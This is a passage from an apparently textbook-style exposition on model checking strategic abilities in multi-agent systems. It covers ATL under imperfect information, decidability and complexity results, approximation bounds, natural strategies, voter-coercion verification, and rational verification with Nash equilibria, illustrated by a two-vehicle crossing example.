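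This plan depends on two assumptions in the definitions. The first is that the vehicles share a clock, since an agent can always tell histories of different lengths apart. If b started counting one step before a, both would go at once and crash. The second is that the vehicles agree on a plan in advance. The opposite plan, in which b goes first, works equally well, but if each vehicle follows the plan in which it goes first, they crash.

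With full sight, they succeed even without memory. Vehicle b waits in s0 and goes in s1, which it can now tell apart.

| What each vehicle sees | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| only its own status | false (ir) | true (iR) |
| the whole state | true (Ir) | true (IR) |

When agents can see the whole state, giving them memory never changes whether an ATL formula is true. When they see only part of it, memory can change the result, but it cannot always make up for what they don't see. For example, without a camera, vehicle a has no strategy that avoids every crash and gets it across whenever b crosses, however much it remembers.

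### Having a winning move and knowing it

In state s2, b has already passed, so a can safely go. The uniform strategy "go whenever waiting" gets it across. But a cannot tell s2 from s0, where b may go at the same time and cause a crash. Whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA is true in s2 therefore depends on the kind of ability in question:

- The coalition C has an *objective* ability to achieve f in state q if it has uniform strategies that achieve f on every path from q, whatever the other agents do.
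- It has a *subjective* ability if the same strategies also achieve f from every state that at least one member of C cannot tell from q.

In s2, a's ability to pass is objective but not subjective. The plan with memory that gets both vehicles across from s0 gives them a subjective ability, because it also works from s1, which b cannot tell from s0, and from s2, which a cannot tell from s0.

The hidden switch separates two things that an agent might know. Once the guard has set the switch to left, pressing left opens the barrier, so a has an objective ability to open it. If the guard has set it to right, a has the same ability by pressing right. Vehicle a therefore knows that it has a winning move. It doesn't know which move wins, because no single button works in both states. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

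- *Knowing that*: for every state that a considers possible, some uniform strategy works from it.
- *Knowing how*: some uniform strategy works from every state that a considers possible.

Jamroga traces this distinction to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and describes constructive strategic logic, which can express both. Its formulas are true or false in sets of states, so a formula can require one strategy to work for the whole set.

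The same logic can express that several agents would know how to succeed if they pooled their information. In Jamroga's example, a company wants to start production but cannot tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms or dominated by a few large ones. One marketing expert can recognise only the market dominated by large firms, and another only the bad market. When the market is good for small firms, neither expert alone can identify the right strategy, but together they can rule out the other two markets. When the market is bad, they can only advise the company to wait and consult them again.

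Subjective ability suits an agent that must work out its own plan. Objective ability suits an engineer who programs the agent and knows which state it will start in. It is also the more cautious choice when the requirement is that an attacker cannot do something, because an attacker may guess the right strategy. The two kinds of ability differ only in how they treat uncertainty about the present state. Before the guard sets the switch, agent a knows the present state and has neither kind of ability to open the barrier.

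### Why partial sight makes checking harder

The backward search for ATL can give wrong answers when agents see only part of the state. For ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F(passedA ∧ passedB), it adds s1 because b can go in s1, and then s0 because a can go while b waits. It therefore reports that both vehicles can get across. But if b has no memory and sees only its own status, it cannot wait in s0 and go in s1, because the two states look the same to it.

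The search fails because it treats each state separately, whereas an agent's choice in one state now fixes its choice in all the states that look the same to it. For example, a doctor may see symptoms that fit two diseases. The doctor can give either of two treatments or order a blood test, which identifies the disease and then returns the doctor to the same choice. A doctor with memory can order the test and then give the right treatment, but a doctor without memory must do the same thing every time, and so either treats without knowing the disease or orders tests forever.

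Yet just after the test, the forgetful doctor knows a strategy that works, such as "always give the first treatment". So ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩X⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is true before the test, although ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is false. This combination is impossible with full sight, because if a coalition can reach a state from which it can force the goal, it can already force the goal now. The backward search relies on this rule, and Jamroga gives its failure as a main reason algorithms for partial sight are so hard to construct.

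When agents have no memory, a checker can still try whole strategies. It picks a uniform strategy for the coalition, deletes every transition that the strategy excludes, and uses an ordinary CTL algorithm to check whether all remaining paths meet the goal. Each check is fast, but there may be many strategies to try. An agent with two actions in each of 20 local states has 2²⁰ strategies, about a million.

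Schobbens showed that the problem is NP-hard, even with a single agent, by turning logical puzzles into games. Jamroga gives a version with two players. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃).

One player, the refuter, picks one of the two bracketed clauses. The other, the verifier, picks a term in that clause, such as ¬x₁, then declares its variable true or false, and wins if this makes the term true. When declaring the value, the verifier sees only the variable, not the clause it came from, so a uniform strategy must give x₁ the same value in both clauses. The verifier has a winning uniform strategy exactly when some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the best-known NP-complete problem.

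Checking a subjective ability that concerns only the next step, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X f, takes polynomial time if the coalition C has at most two members but is NP-complete if it has three or more. Despite this complexity, practical tools mostly use strategies without memory. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) call these strategies a standard choice that is directly relevant to tools such as MCMAS.

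### Why memory makes the problem undecidable

If agents see only part of the system's state and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can check every ATL formula on every model. Alur and colleagues announced this on the basis of an unpublished result by Yannakakis, and other researchers repeated it for years without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea published one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They show how to turn any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, into a game with three agents. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever halts, so none can determine the winner of every such game.

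The game has finitely many states, so no state can store an unlimited tape. Dima and Ţiplea instead store the tape in the tree of possible runs. The choices of agent 3, the opponent, keep creating new runs, and after n steps there are n + 1. Side by side, these runs represent the tape. One represents its left edge, and the others alternately represent cells and the separators between them. Agents 1 and 2 form the coalition and must keep every run out of an error state. They can do this only by choosing actions that simulate the machine correctly.

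These runs are alternative histories, so events in one cannot directly affect another. Uniformity links them because agent 1 cannot tell the run for a cell from the run for the separator on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell the run for that separator from the run for the next cell.

Suppose that the head is at some cell and has to move right:

1. In that cell's run, agent 1 must take the action that represents this move, because any other action leads to the error state.
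2. Agent 1 therefore takes the same action in the run for the separator on the right. This brings that run to a state where agent 2 must take the matching action.
3. Agent 2 therefore takes the matching action in the next cell's run too, and that cell now records that the head has arrived.

For a move to the left, agents 1 and 2 swap roles. If the machine never halts, they can keep choosing correct actions forever. If it halts, they eventually have no correct action left, and some run reaches the error state. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, where "ok" is true everywhere except in the error state, is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts.

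The agents' strategies in this proof are easy to compute. The difficulty arises because each agent is unable to tell apart some runs that the other can. With one agent in the coalition, the problem is decidable, though it takes exponential time in the worst case. The same holds for a coalition whose members share everything they see during play, which Jamroga describes as a single agent in disguise. No single method works for all games with larger coalitions, though some, such as the crossing, are easy.

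### Upper and lower bounds

When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an engineer may still be able to bound it. Checking the formula as if the coalition could see everything gives an upper bound, because a coalition that fails with full sight also fails when it sees less. For example, vehicle a cannot force its own passage from s0 even with full sight, so there is no need to check whether it can do so without a camera. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Dima and Jamroga, 2022) describes security as roughly the inability of unauthorised users to complete certain tasks. An upper bound can establish such an inability, so it is often enough for security work.

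A lower bound requires a search that may miss abilities but never reports a false one. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) tested a direct adaptation of the backward search. The adaptation was much faster than exact checking, but its answers did not correlate with the correct ones on the formulas tested.

In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) found a search that does give a lower bound. For a single agent, two changes are enough: the search starts only from states in which the agent knows it has reached the goal, and it adds a state only if one action works from every state the agent cannot tell from it. For larger coalitions, this search can still report false abilities, so the three also changed the backward step to count moving between states that look alike as part of a single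 step. They tried the method on the card game bridge, where a player needs a strategy that works for every hand the opponents might hold.

The two bounds give the correct answer if they agree; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. They always agreed in the experiments of *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), but they disagree at the crossing. When neither vehicle has memory, the upper bound for getting both across is "true", because they could do it if they had full sight. The correct answer is "false", so any valid lower bound must also be "false".

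Approximation is also possible in the undecidable case, although no such procedure can decide every case. *Reasoning About Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* describes a procedure that looks for submodels of the original on which parts of the formula are decidable, then uses a CTL\* checker to combine the results.

### Restricting memory or sight

Another option is to give agents limited memory. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, regards strategies without memory as too weak to describe what agents can do and strategies with unlimited memory as too strong, and lists several definitions in between. At the crossing, vehicle b needs only one bit, to record whether it has already waited for one step, and vehicle a needs no memory. The engineer can add the bit to b's local state and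 check strategies without memory. A "true" result means the coalition has the ability, but after a "false" result, a coalition with one more bit might still succeed.

The engineer can also keep unlimited memory but restrict who sees what. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem becomes decidable when the agents' observations are hierarchical, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Dima and Ţiplea's proof does not work for such systems because it needs two agents who can each distinguish things the other cannot.

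The crossing is not hierarchical if each vehicle sees only its own status. It becomes hierarchical if vehicle a has a camera that shows when b has passed, because a can then tell all five states apart and so sees at least as much as b. In many real systems, the agents cannot be ranked this way. For instance, delivery robots from two companies may each have information that the other lacks.

### Strategies that a person could follow

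Natural strategies limit the complexity of the plan itself. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. At every step, the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule applies in all remaining cases. If the agent has partial sight, the conditions may refer only to what it knows, which makes the strategy uniform. If it has memory, they may also describe patterns in the history. Vehicle b's part in the plan for the crossing needs three rules:

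1. If this is the first step, wait.
2. If b knows that it is still waiting to cross, go.
3. Otherwise, wait.

A natural strategy's complexity is usually measured by the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^≤k f means that C can force f with strategies whose total complexity is at most k. Only finitely many lists of rules are that short, so a checker can in principle try them all. When agents have memory but see only part of the state, model checking is PSPACE-complete for these bounded strategies and undecidable for unrestricted ones.

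A negative answer here means only that no simple plan works. That may be what an engineer wants to know about a human user, since a voter who needs forty rules to keep a vote secret is not well protected. It is less reassuring about an attacker, who can have a computer follow the forty rules. The number of symbols in a plan may also be a poor measure of how hard the plan is to follow, and Malvone treats the choice of measure as an open question.

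Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, point out that a short plan can be impossible to carry out. A delivery drone may remember its route but run out of battery on the way. In their model, therefore, every action uses a set amount of a resource, and each agent has a limited supply that it cannot refill. They also replace true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, so that a goal such as keeping a safe distance can be partly met. If the limits on complexity and resource use are fixed in advance and the strategies use no memory, checking takes polynomial time.

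### Can a coercer control a voter?

Elections are a natural test for these methods because they depend on what people can see and prove. Jamroga and colleagues model a voter, a coercer and two candidates. The voter chooses a candidate. On leaving the polling station, she either gives the coercer proof of her vote, such as a photograph of the ballot, or refuses. The coercer then either punishes her or doesn't. The game tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states. The coercer does not see the vote itself, so if the voter refuses to give proof, the coercer cannot tell whom she voted for.

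Suppose that the coercer wants a vote for candidate 1. The formula

⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(¬pun → vote₁)

means that the coercer can ensure that the voter eventually either has voted for candidate 1 or suffers punishment. It is true in the initial state. The coercer spares her only on seeing a proof of a vote for candidate 1, and punishes her in all other cases. This strategy is uniform, because it prescribes the same action for every voter who refuses to give a proof. The voter, for her part, has no strategy that avoids both punishment and a vote for candidate 1.

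But a coercer who punishes everyone would make the formula true as well, and could do so even if proofs did not exist. Jamroga and colleagues give two further formulas that take the coercer's knowledge into account:

- ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(¬K(c, vote₁) → pun): the coercer can ensure that the voter is eventually punished unless the coercer has learned that she obeyed.
- ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(K(c, vote₁) → ¬pun): the coercer can ensure that a voter who has proved her obedience escapes punishment.

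Both formulas are true, and the coercer's original strategy achieves both, so the voter has a reason to obey. Even these formulas don't test whether the voting system is at fault. Without proofs, the coercer would never learn how anyone voted, but could again make both true by punishing everyone.

Jamroga states a requirement that does depend on the voting system, namely that the voter cannot prove her vote to the coercer even if she cooperates. In this model, it becomes

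¬⟨⟨v, c⟩⟩F K(c, vote₁).

The requirement fails because the voter can vote for candidate 1 and hand over the proof. If the engineer removes the action of giving a proof, the requirement holds. The coercer can still hurt people but can no longer reward them for obeying.

Selene, an electronic voting protocol, lets voters check their votes without giving them proof of how they voted that would convince someone else. The election authorities publish each vote next to a tracking number, and each voter can look up her own. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) explains that she receives her number only after the authorities publish the tally. A voter under pressure can therefore pick a published number next to a vote for the coercer's candidate and claim it as hers. The coercer cannot tell whether it is.

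*Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) models the Selene voting protocol with voters, coercers and the election infrastructure as separate agents. Most earlier formal work on voting protocols had concentrated on cryptography. The paper's introductory example is an asynchronous version of the small voting game, in which the voter has nine local states and the coercer has seven. Of the 63 combinations, 13 are reachable. With n voters and a coercer who keeps a separate record of each, the number of reachable states grows to 13ⁿ, or 371,293 for five voters.

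Kurpiewski and colleagues combined several methods to handle larger models. They computed upper and lower bounds and searched for uniform strategies one choice at a time, discarding partial strategies that were no better than others they had found. They also used partial-order reduction, which avoids exploring different orders of independent events, and ran parts of the search in parallel.

Together, these methods let the team verify requirements on much more sophisticated models than before. In an earlier attempt on Selene, members of the team used an extremely simple model, and performance was still disappointing. The new model of Selene is still simpler than a real election. The slides *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* (2022) call the bounds, the partial-order reduction and the plain search, alone or in parallel, very promising, but leave out the version that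 discards inferior strategies. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) still describes verifying strategic abilities under partial sight and without memory as notoriously challenging.

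## Adding goals and checking rational behaviour

The coercer in the small voting game has power over the voter only because she wants to avoid punishment, but the model does not include her preferences. ATL does not account for agents' goals either, so a coalition's strategy must work against everything the other agents could do, even actions that would defeat their own goals. An engineer who knows the agents' goals can instead exclude runs that they would have no reason to bring about.

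### Runs that nobody would choose

An engineer can model the agents as nondeterministic programs, with the nondeterminism representing their choices, and check them with an ordinary model checker. The result is correct, but it covers everything the agents could do. For example, eBay auctions have deadlines, and many bidders wait until the last moment, which leaves rivals no time to outbid them. This is called sniping. A transition system of the auction contains runs with sniping, but also runs in which people bid at random or never bid for things they want. It gives no reason to expect one kind of run more than another, so a designer who relies on it alone will not predict sniping.

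Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that it matters little whether a requirement holds on all runs if some of those runs involve irrational choices. They use rational verification, which checks whether the requirement holds on the runs that rational choices could produce. This also changes what counts as correct behaviour. The agents in an auction, for example, have different owners with different aims, so no single specification describes what all of them should do. Each agent behaves correctly if it pursues its own goal as well as the other agents allow.

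To make this exact, the engineer gives each agent i a preference relation ≽ᵢ, where ρ ≽ᵢ ρ′ means that i likes run ρ at least as much as run ρ′. There are usually infinitely many runs, so the engineer needs a short way to describe the relation. The simplest is to give the agent a goal, written as an LTL formula γᵢ. The agent prefers every run that satisfies γᵢ to every run that doesn't, and is otherwise indifferent.

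A strategy profile σ contains one strategy for each agent and so determines a single run, ρ(σ). The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other strategy σ′ᵢ that i could use,

ρ(σ) ≽ᵢ ρ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ contains the strategies of all agents except i. When the preferences come from goals, this means that an agent who misses its goal would also miss it under any other strategy, as long as the others kept theirs. Researchers study four questions about a game and its equilibria:

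| Name | Question |
|---|---|
| Is-NE | Is this particular strategy profile a Nash equilibrium? |
| Non-Emptiness | Does the game have a Nash equilibrium? |
| E-Nash | Does f hold on the run of some Nash equilibrium? |
| A-Nash | Does f hold on the run of every Nash equilibrium? |

E-Nash and A-Nash correspond to CTL's E and A, with equilibrium runs in place of all runs.

### Two sets of goals for the crossing

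Suppose that each vehicle's only goal is to pass, written F passedA and F passedB. The vehicles observe the whole state, and their strategies may depend on the history. If both go at the same step, they crash and neither passes. Vehicle a would gain by deviating, because it could wait for that step, let b through and go next. No run with a crash therefore comes from an equilibrium, so A-Nash is true for G ¬crash, although the ordinary check of AG ¬crash fails in s0.

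The same reasoning rules out endless waiting. If b waits forever, a gains by going, and if a has passed and b never follows, b gains by going. Both vehicles therefore pass in every equilibrium, so A-Nash is also true for F(passedA ∧ passedB), even though its ordinary counterpart, AF(passedA ∧ passedB), is false.

Now suppose that each vehicle wants to pass first. Vehicle a's goal becomes F(passedA ∧ ¬passedB), and b's becomes F(passedB ∧ ¬passedA). If both go at the first step, they crash and both miss their goals. If a waited instead, b would pass first, so a gains nothing by deviating. The same is true of b, so the crash is now an equilibrium.

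| What happens from s0 | Equilibrium if each wants to pass? | Equilibrium if each wants to pass first? |
|---|---|---|
| both go at the first step | no | yes |
| both wait for a while, then go together | no | no |
| a goes at the first step, b goes later | yes | yes |
| a goes at the first step, b never goes | no | yes |
| both wait forever | no | no |

Both columns have the same states, transitions and moves. With the second set of goals, E-Nash is still true for G ¬crash because one vehicle may go while the other waits. A-Nash, however, is false.

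What the vehicles can observe and remember also affects whether every equilibrium is safe. Suppose the vehicles have the first set of goals and each observes only its own status. If a vehicle can count steps, its strategy amounts to choosing a step at which to go. Two vehicles that choose the same step crash, but either could have passed by choosing a later one, so every equilibrium is still safe. Without memory, each vehicle can only go whenever it is waiting or never go. If both go, they crash, but neither gains by switching, because a vehicle that never goes doesn't pass either. The crash is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither vehicle has the goal of being first.

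### How a checker finds equilibria

A checker does not have to try every strategy profile. It can search for runs on which no agent that misses its goal could have done better. The search relies on an old idea from the theory of repeated games, that the other agents can punish whoever deviates:

1. Guess which agents reach their goals. Call the rest losers.
2. For each loser, find the states in which all the other agents together can force it to miss its goal.
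3. Delete every joint action from which a loser could escape, by changing its own action, to a state outside that set.
4. Look for a run in what remains on which exactly the guessed agents reach their goals and f holds.

At the crossing, suppose the guess is that a loses. If a only wants to pass, b can make it fail only in s4, after a crash. At s0, a could deviate from (go, go) by waiting, which leads to s2, and from (wait, wait) by going, which leads to s1, so a passes on every remaining equilibrium run. If a instead wants to be first, b can make it fail in s0 by going at once, and a has already failed in s2. Step 3 therefore keeps (go, go), and the checker finds the crash.

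For goals in LTL, the checker must also track how much of each goal the run has fulfilled so far, which makes the graph far larger. Gutierrez and colleagues reduce the problem to a collection of parity games, a method they implemented in the tool EVE. In a parity game, two players move through a graph whose states carry numbers, and the first player wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. The researchers' framework represents strategies as finite-state machines, which are as powerful here as strategies with unlimited memory. Bisimilar systems have the same equilibria in this framework, which is not always true under the usual definition of a strategy.

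### Strategy Logic

ATL can't express that a profile is an equilibrium. Testing for one requires holding b's strategy fixed while trying alternatives for a, then holding a's original strategy fixed while trying alternatives for b. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ f is true if a has a suitable strategy, but it doesn't name that strategy, so no other part of the formula can refer to it. A ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operator nested inside f introduces new strategies instead of keeping the earlier ones. ATL\* has the same limitation.

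Strategy Logic separates choosing a strategy from using it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman devised the first version for two players who take turns, and Mogavero and colleagues extended it to any number of agents who move at once. It adds three constructions to LTL:

- ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ f: there is a strategy x such that f.
- x f: for every strategy x, f.
- (a, x) f: f holds when agent a uses strategy x.

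The following formula then means that the crossing has a Nash equilibrium whose run satisfies f:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ (a, x) (b, y) [ (⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (a, z) γₐ → γₐ) ∧ (⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (b, z) γ_b → γ_b) ∧ f ].

The first bracketed implication means that if some strategy z would achieve a's goal while b keeps to y, then x already achieves it. The second is the same condition for b. Replacing the two opening quantifiers with "for every strategy", and requiring f only when both implications hold, turns E-Nash into A-Nash. Because strategies have names, a formula can also bind two agents to the same strategy x, or let one agent switch strategy during a run while the others keep theirs.

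This freedom makes formulas harder to check. The running time of Mogavero and colleagues' algorithm is polynomial in the size of the game, but it can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of the formula. Each switch between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" can add another exponential. The formula for an equilibrium has only one such switch, so it avoids the worst of this growth. A fragment of the logic that allows only one goal at a time is no harder to check than ATL\*, but it can't express an equilibrium, which compares several goals under several assignments of strategies.

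In this approach, the agents' goals appear only in the formula, not in the game. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) instead adds preferences to the model, as an ordering of the possible runs for each agent and state. An agent's preferences can therefore change as the game proceeds.

### Models with goals, and what they cost

In an iterated Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has an LTL goal. In every round, all the agents set their variables at once, to any values they like. The game has no other rules. A reactive module game adds rules in the form of guarded commands, each of which pairs a condition with an assignment that the agent may choose when the condition holds. Vehicle a could look like this:

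```
module VehicleA controls enteredA
  init
    true         ~> enteredA := false
  update
    not enteredA ~> enteredA := true
    true         ~> enteredA := enteredA
```

While a is waiting, it can choose either update command, to enter the junction or to leave things as they are. Once it has entered, nothing changes. Only one module may control each variable, but the other modules may read it. This simple version has no variable for a crash, so the goals must describe one. The vehicles crash if both variables become true in the same step:

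F(¬enteredA ∧ ¬enteredB ∧ X(enteredA ∧ enteredB)).

Vehicle a passes if enteredA becomes true at some point and this formula is false.

For LTL goals, E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete in both kinds of game, so the guarded commands do not raise the worst-case complexity. A two-player game in which one player has the goal f and the other has the goal ¬f shows why E-Nash is so hard. In any equilibrium where f holds, the second player cannot make it fail, so the first player's strategy forces f. Conversely, if the first player can force f, any profile that contains the winning strategy is an equilibrium. E-Nash is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a program can meet an LTL specification against every possible input, which takes doubly exponential time. Is-NE is only PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking, because the strategies are given.

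Simpler goals bring the cost down. A GR(1) formula has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

which means that if every p happens infinitely often, every q does too. With mean-payoff goals, each agent wants a high long-run average of some number attached to the states.

| Agents' goals | Requirement f | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
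| GR(1) | GR(1) | fixed-parameter tractable (manageable if one chosen parameter stays small) |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) explains why the complexity is lower for mean payoffs. An agent's punishment value is the average payoff to which the other agents can limit it. Given these values, the checker removes the moves that would let an agent escape punishment. It then looks for a path that satisfies f and gives every agent at least its punishment value. If f is a GR(1) formula, a linear program can find the path.

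Partial sight has the opposite effect. With more than two players, Gutierrez and colleagues note, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists becomes undecidable.

### Chance and unknown rules

In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, a joint action leads to each possible next state with some probability, and the agents may randomise too. An agent might then maximise an expected reward or the probability of reaching its goal. If each agent's only aim is to satisfy its LTL goal with probability one, rational verification is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

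Checking only deterministic strategies can miss equilibria in which the vehicles crash. Suppose that passing first is worth 1 to each vehicle, passing second is worth ½, and a crash or endless waiting is worth 0. With deterministic strategies, no equilibrium contains a crash, because either vehicle would do better by waiting and passing second. But in another equilibrium, each vehicle tosses a fair coin at every step in s0 to decide whether to go. If a goes, it is equally likely to pass first or crash, which is worth ½. If a waits, it is equally likely to pass second or start again, which is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. Neither action is better, so a has no reason to stop tossing the coin. At each step the vehicles crash with probability ¼ and start again with probability ¼, so they eventually crash with probability ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓.

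All these methods need a complete model of the game. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) covers games with unknown transition probabilities, which agents learn to play over many finite episodes. An automaton tracks each agent's goal and gives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the goal holds, so the average reward is the probability of success. If an agent's goal is to make something unlikely, the reward is reversed. The aim is to find an equilibrium in which a chosen agent succeeds with at least a required probability.

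After training, Adalat and colleagues measure how much any single agent could gain by deviating, a quantity called exploitability. If it is at most ε, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. At the crossing, when each vehicle only wants to pass, the profile in which both go at once has exploitability 1, because a vehicle that waits instead raises its chance of passing from 0 to 1. They tried the method on eight games. Fresh episodes give statistical bounds on each agent's chance of success. The evidence for stability is weaker, because a limited search for a better strategy may miss one. The method also can't show that no suitable equilibrium exists.

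### Several equilibria, or none

When each vehicle only wants to pass, the crossing has one equilibrium in which a goes at the first step and another in which b does. If a follows its strategy from the first equilibrium and b follows its strategy from the second, both go at the first step and crash. Every equilibrium is safe, but this combination of strategies is not an equilibrium, so A-Nash doesn't cover it. A-Nash prevents an engineer from picking one convenient equilibrium out of many, but it still assumes that the agents have settled on the same one.

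*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) narrows the choice by considering only deterministic equilibria that meet a condition on social welfare or are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. This removes wasteful equilibria but doesn't narrow the choice here, because both vehicles reach their goals in either case. A traffic rule that gives one vehicle priority would help, and the engineer could then check the equilibrium it selects.

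In games where one of two players gains exactly what the other loses, the usual argument for expecting agents to play an equilibrium assumes that each knows the other is rational and knows what the other believes. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) assumes only that the plausible actions are best responses to some common belief about the opponent, and that they stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones. But its argument depends on such games almost always having a single equilibrium, so it gives little reason to expect equilibrium play at a crossing that has several equilibria.

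A game may also have no equilibrium. In the matching game, where two agents choose 0 or 1, suppose agent a wants the numbers to match and agent b wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them could do better by switching, so no deterministic equilibrium exists. A-Nash is then true for every requirement, even an impossible one, because there are no equilibrium runs that could violate the requirement. An engineer should therefore check Non-Emptiness before trusting a positive answer to A-Nash.

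Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls a related problem the "temptation of chaos". In one example, a mean-payoff game, a certain player always receives 0, yet the requirement that this player receive more than 1 passes the check because the game has no equilibrium of the required kind. Brice instead finds the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists and checks the requirement on all ε-equilibria for that ε. This gives the right answer in the example and, in general, takes a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems.

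### Wrong goals and wrong moves

Whether the crossing is safe depends on whether the drivers want to pass or to pass first, a difference that is easy to overlook when writing a specification. Even the goal of passing first is incomplete, because it makes passing second as bad as crashing. A driver who prefers passing second to crashing would never crash in a deterministic equilibrium. An engineer who isn't sure about the goals can repeat the check with several versions, and should distrust a guarantee that holds for only one.

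Mistakes about moves are also harder to guard against than in ATL, where the engineer can safely include any move that an opponent might have. No such rule works for equilibria. With the first set of goals, the crash fails to be an equilibrium only because each vehicle could wait. If the real vehicles have no brakes, both must go and the crash is the only possible outcome, so the extra move in the model creates a false guarantee. In other games, leaving out a move could also create a false guarantee by removing a harmful equilibrium.

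### Threats, alliances and mistakes

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose b's driver can react to a's move within the same step, and both vehicles prefer passing first to passing second, and passing second to a crash. If b plans to go whatever a does, a's best response is to let b pass first, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if a went anyway, b would do better to wait than to crash. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every history, including those the agents never expect. This requirement rules out b's threat, so a passes first.

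Nash equilibrium also considers only one deviating agent at a time. Suppose two robots want to move a crate that moves only if both push. "Neither ever pushes" is an equilibrium, because one robot achieves nothing by pushing alone. If the robots can make binding agreements, they will agree to push. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the set of outcomes from which no group of agents can deviate in a way that benefits all its members whatever the other agents do. It excludes the outcome in which neither robot pushes. For LTL goals, the core is never empty, and ATL\* can express membership in it, though the checks remain 2EXPTIME-complete.

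An outcome can be in the core without being a Nash equilibrium, so the core is not simply a stricter test. If each vehicle wants to pass first, endless waiting is in the core, because neither vehicle can guarantee passing first and they can't both do so. But endless waiting isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either vehicle could pass first by going while the other waits.

Li and colleagues assume much less about the agents. They require only that an agent avoid dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than some other strategy no matter what the other agents do. Their running example also has two vehicles at a crossing. Each wants to cross, but above all to avoid a collision. A vehicle has an undominated strategy that avoids a collision at the next step, but none that guarantees it will cross. Going at once is also undominated, because it works if the other vehicle waits. Two vehicles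 that are rational in this sense may therefore still crash. The agents no longer have to predict one another, but the engineer loses the guarantee that held in every equilibrium.

People are often not perfectly rational. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, notes that human drivers misperceive things, have limited attention and differ in how much risk they accept. It replaces Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better strategies more often but not always. A parameter λ sets how rational they are. As λ grows, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 they act at random, so the drivers at the crossing would crash at the first step with probability ¼, whatever their goals. Only experiments can show whether agents built on language models are rational enough for an equilibrium to predict what they do.

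### Designing one agent for rational company

An engineer often controls only one agent. Suppose vehicle a runs the engineer's program and vehicle b belongs to someone else. The engineer can fix a's strategy and require only that the other agents' strategies be best responses to it and to one another. The equilibrium then does not depend on a's preferences.

If a runs the program "go at the first step" and b only wants to pass, b will wait for one step and then go, so both get across. But if b wants to pass first, it has already failed, so every response is equally good for b, including the one that causes a crash. The program "wait until b has passed, then go" is better because it avoids a crash whatever b does, and both vehicles get across if b wants to pass, whether first or not. As before, a needs a camera to follow this program.

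Finding such a program automatically is called rational synthesis. In the non-cooperative version, the program must meet its requirement against every rational response from the other agents. The cooperative version requires only one rational response for which the program succeeds, which suits an engineer who can also suggest to the others what to do. In the crossing example, no strategy guarantees that agent a passes whatever agent b does, but the waiting program gets a across whenever b acts rationally towards its own goal of passing.

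Checking a given program can have much lower complexity than 2EXPTIME when the goals are simple. Brice builds the program's choices into the game graph and adds a player with no goal to make any choices the program leaves open. For parity and mean-payoff goals, the check is coNP-complete. The check is undecidable in energy games, where each agent must keep a resource from running out.

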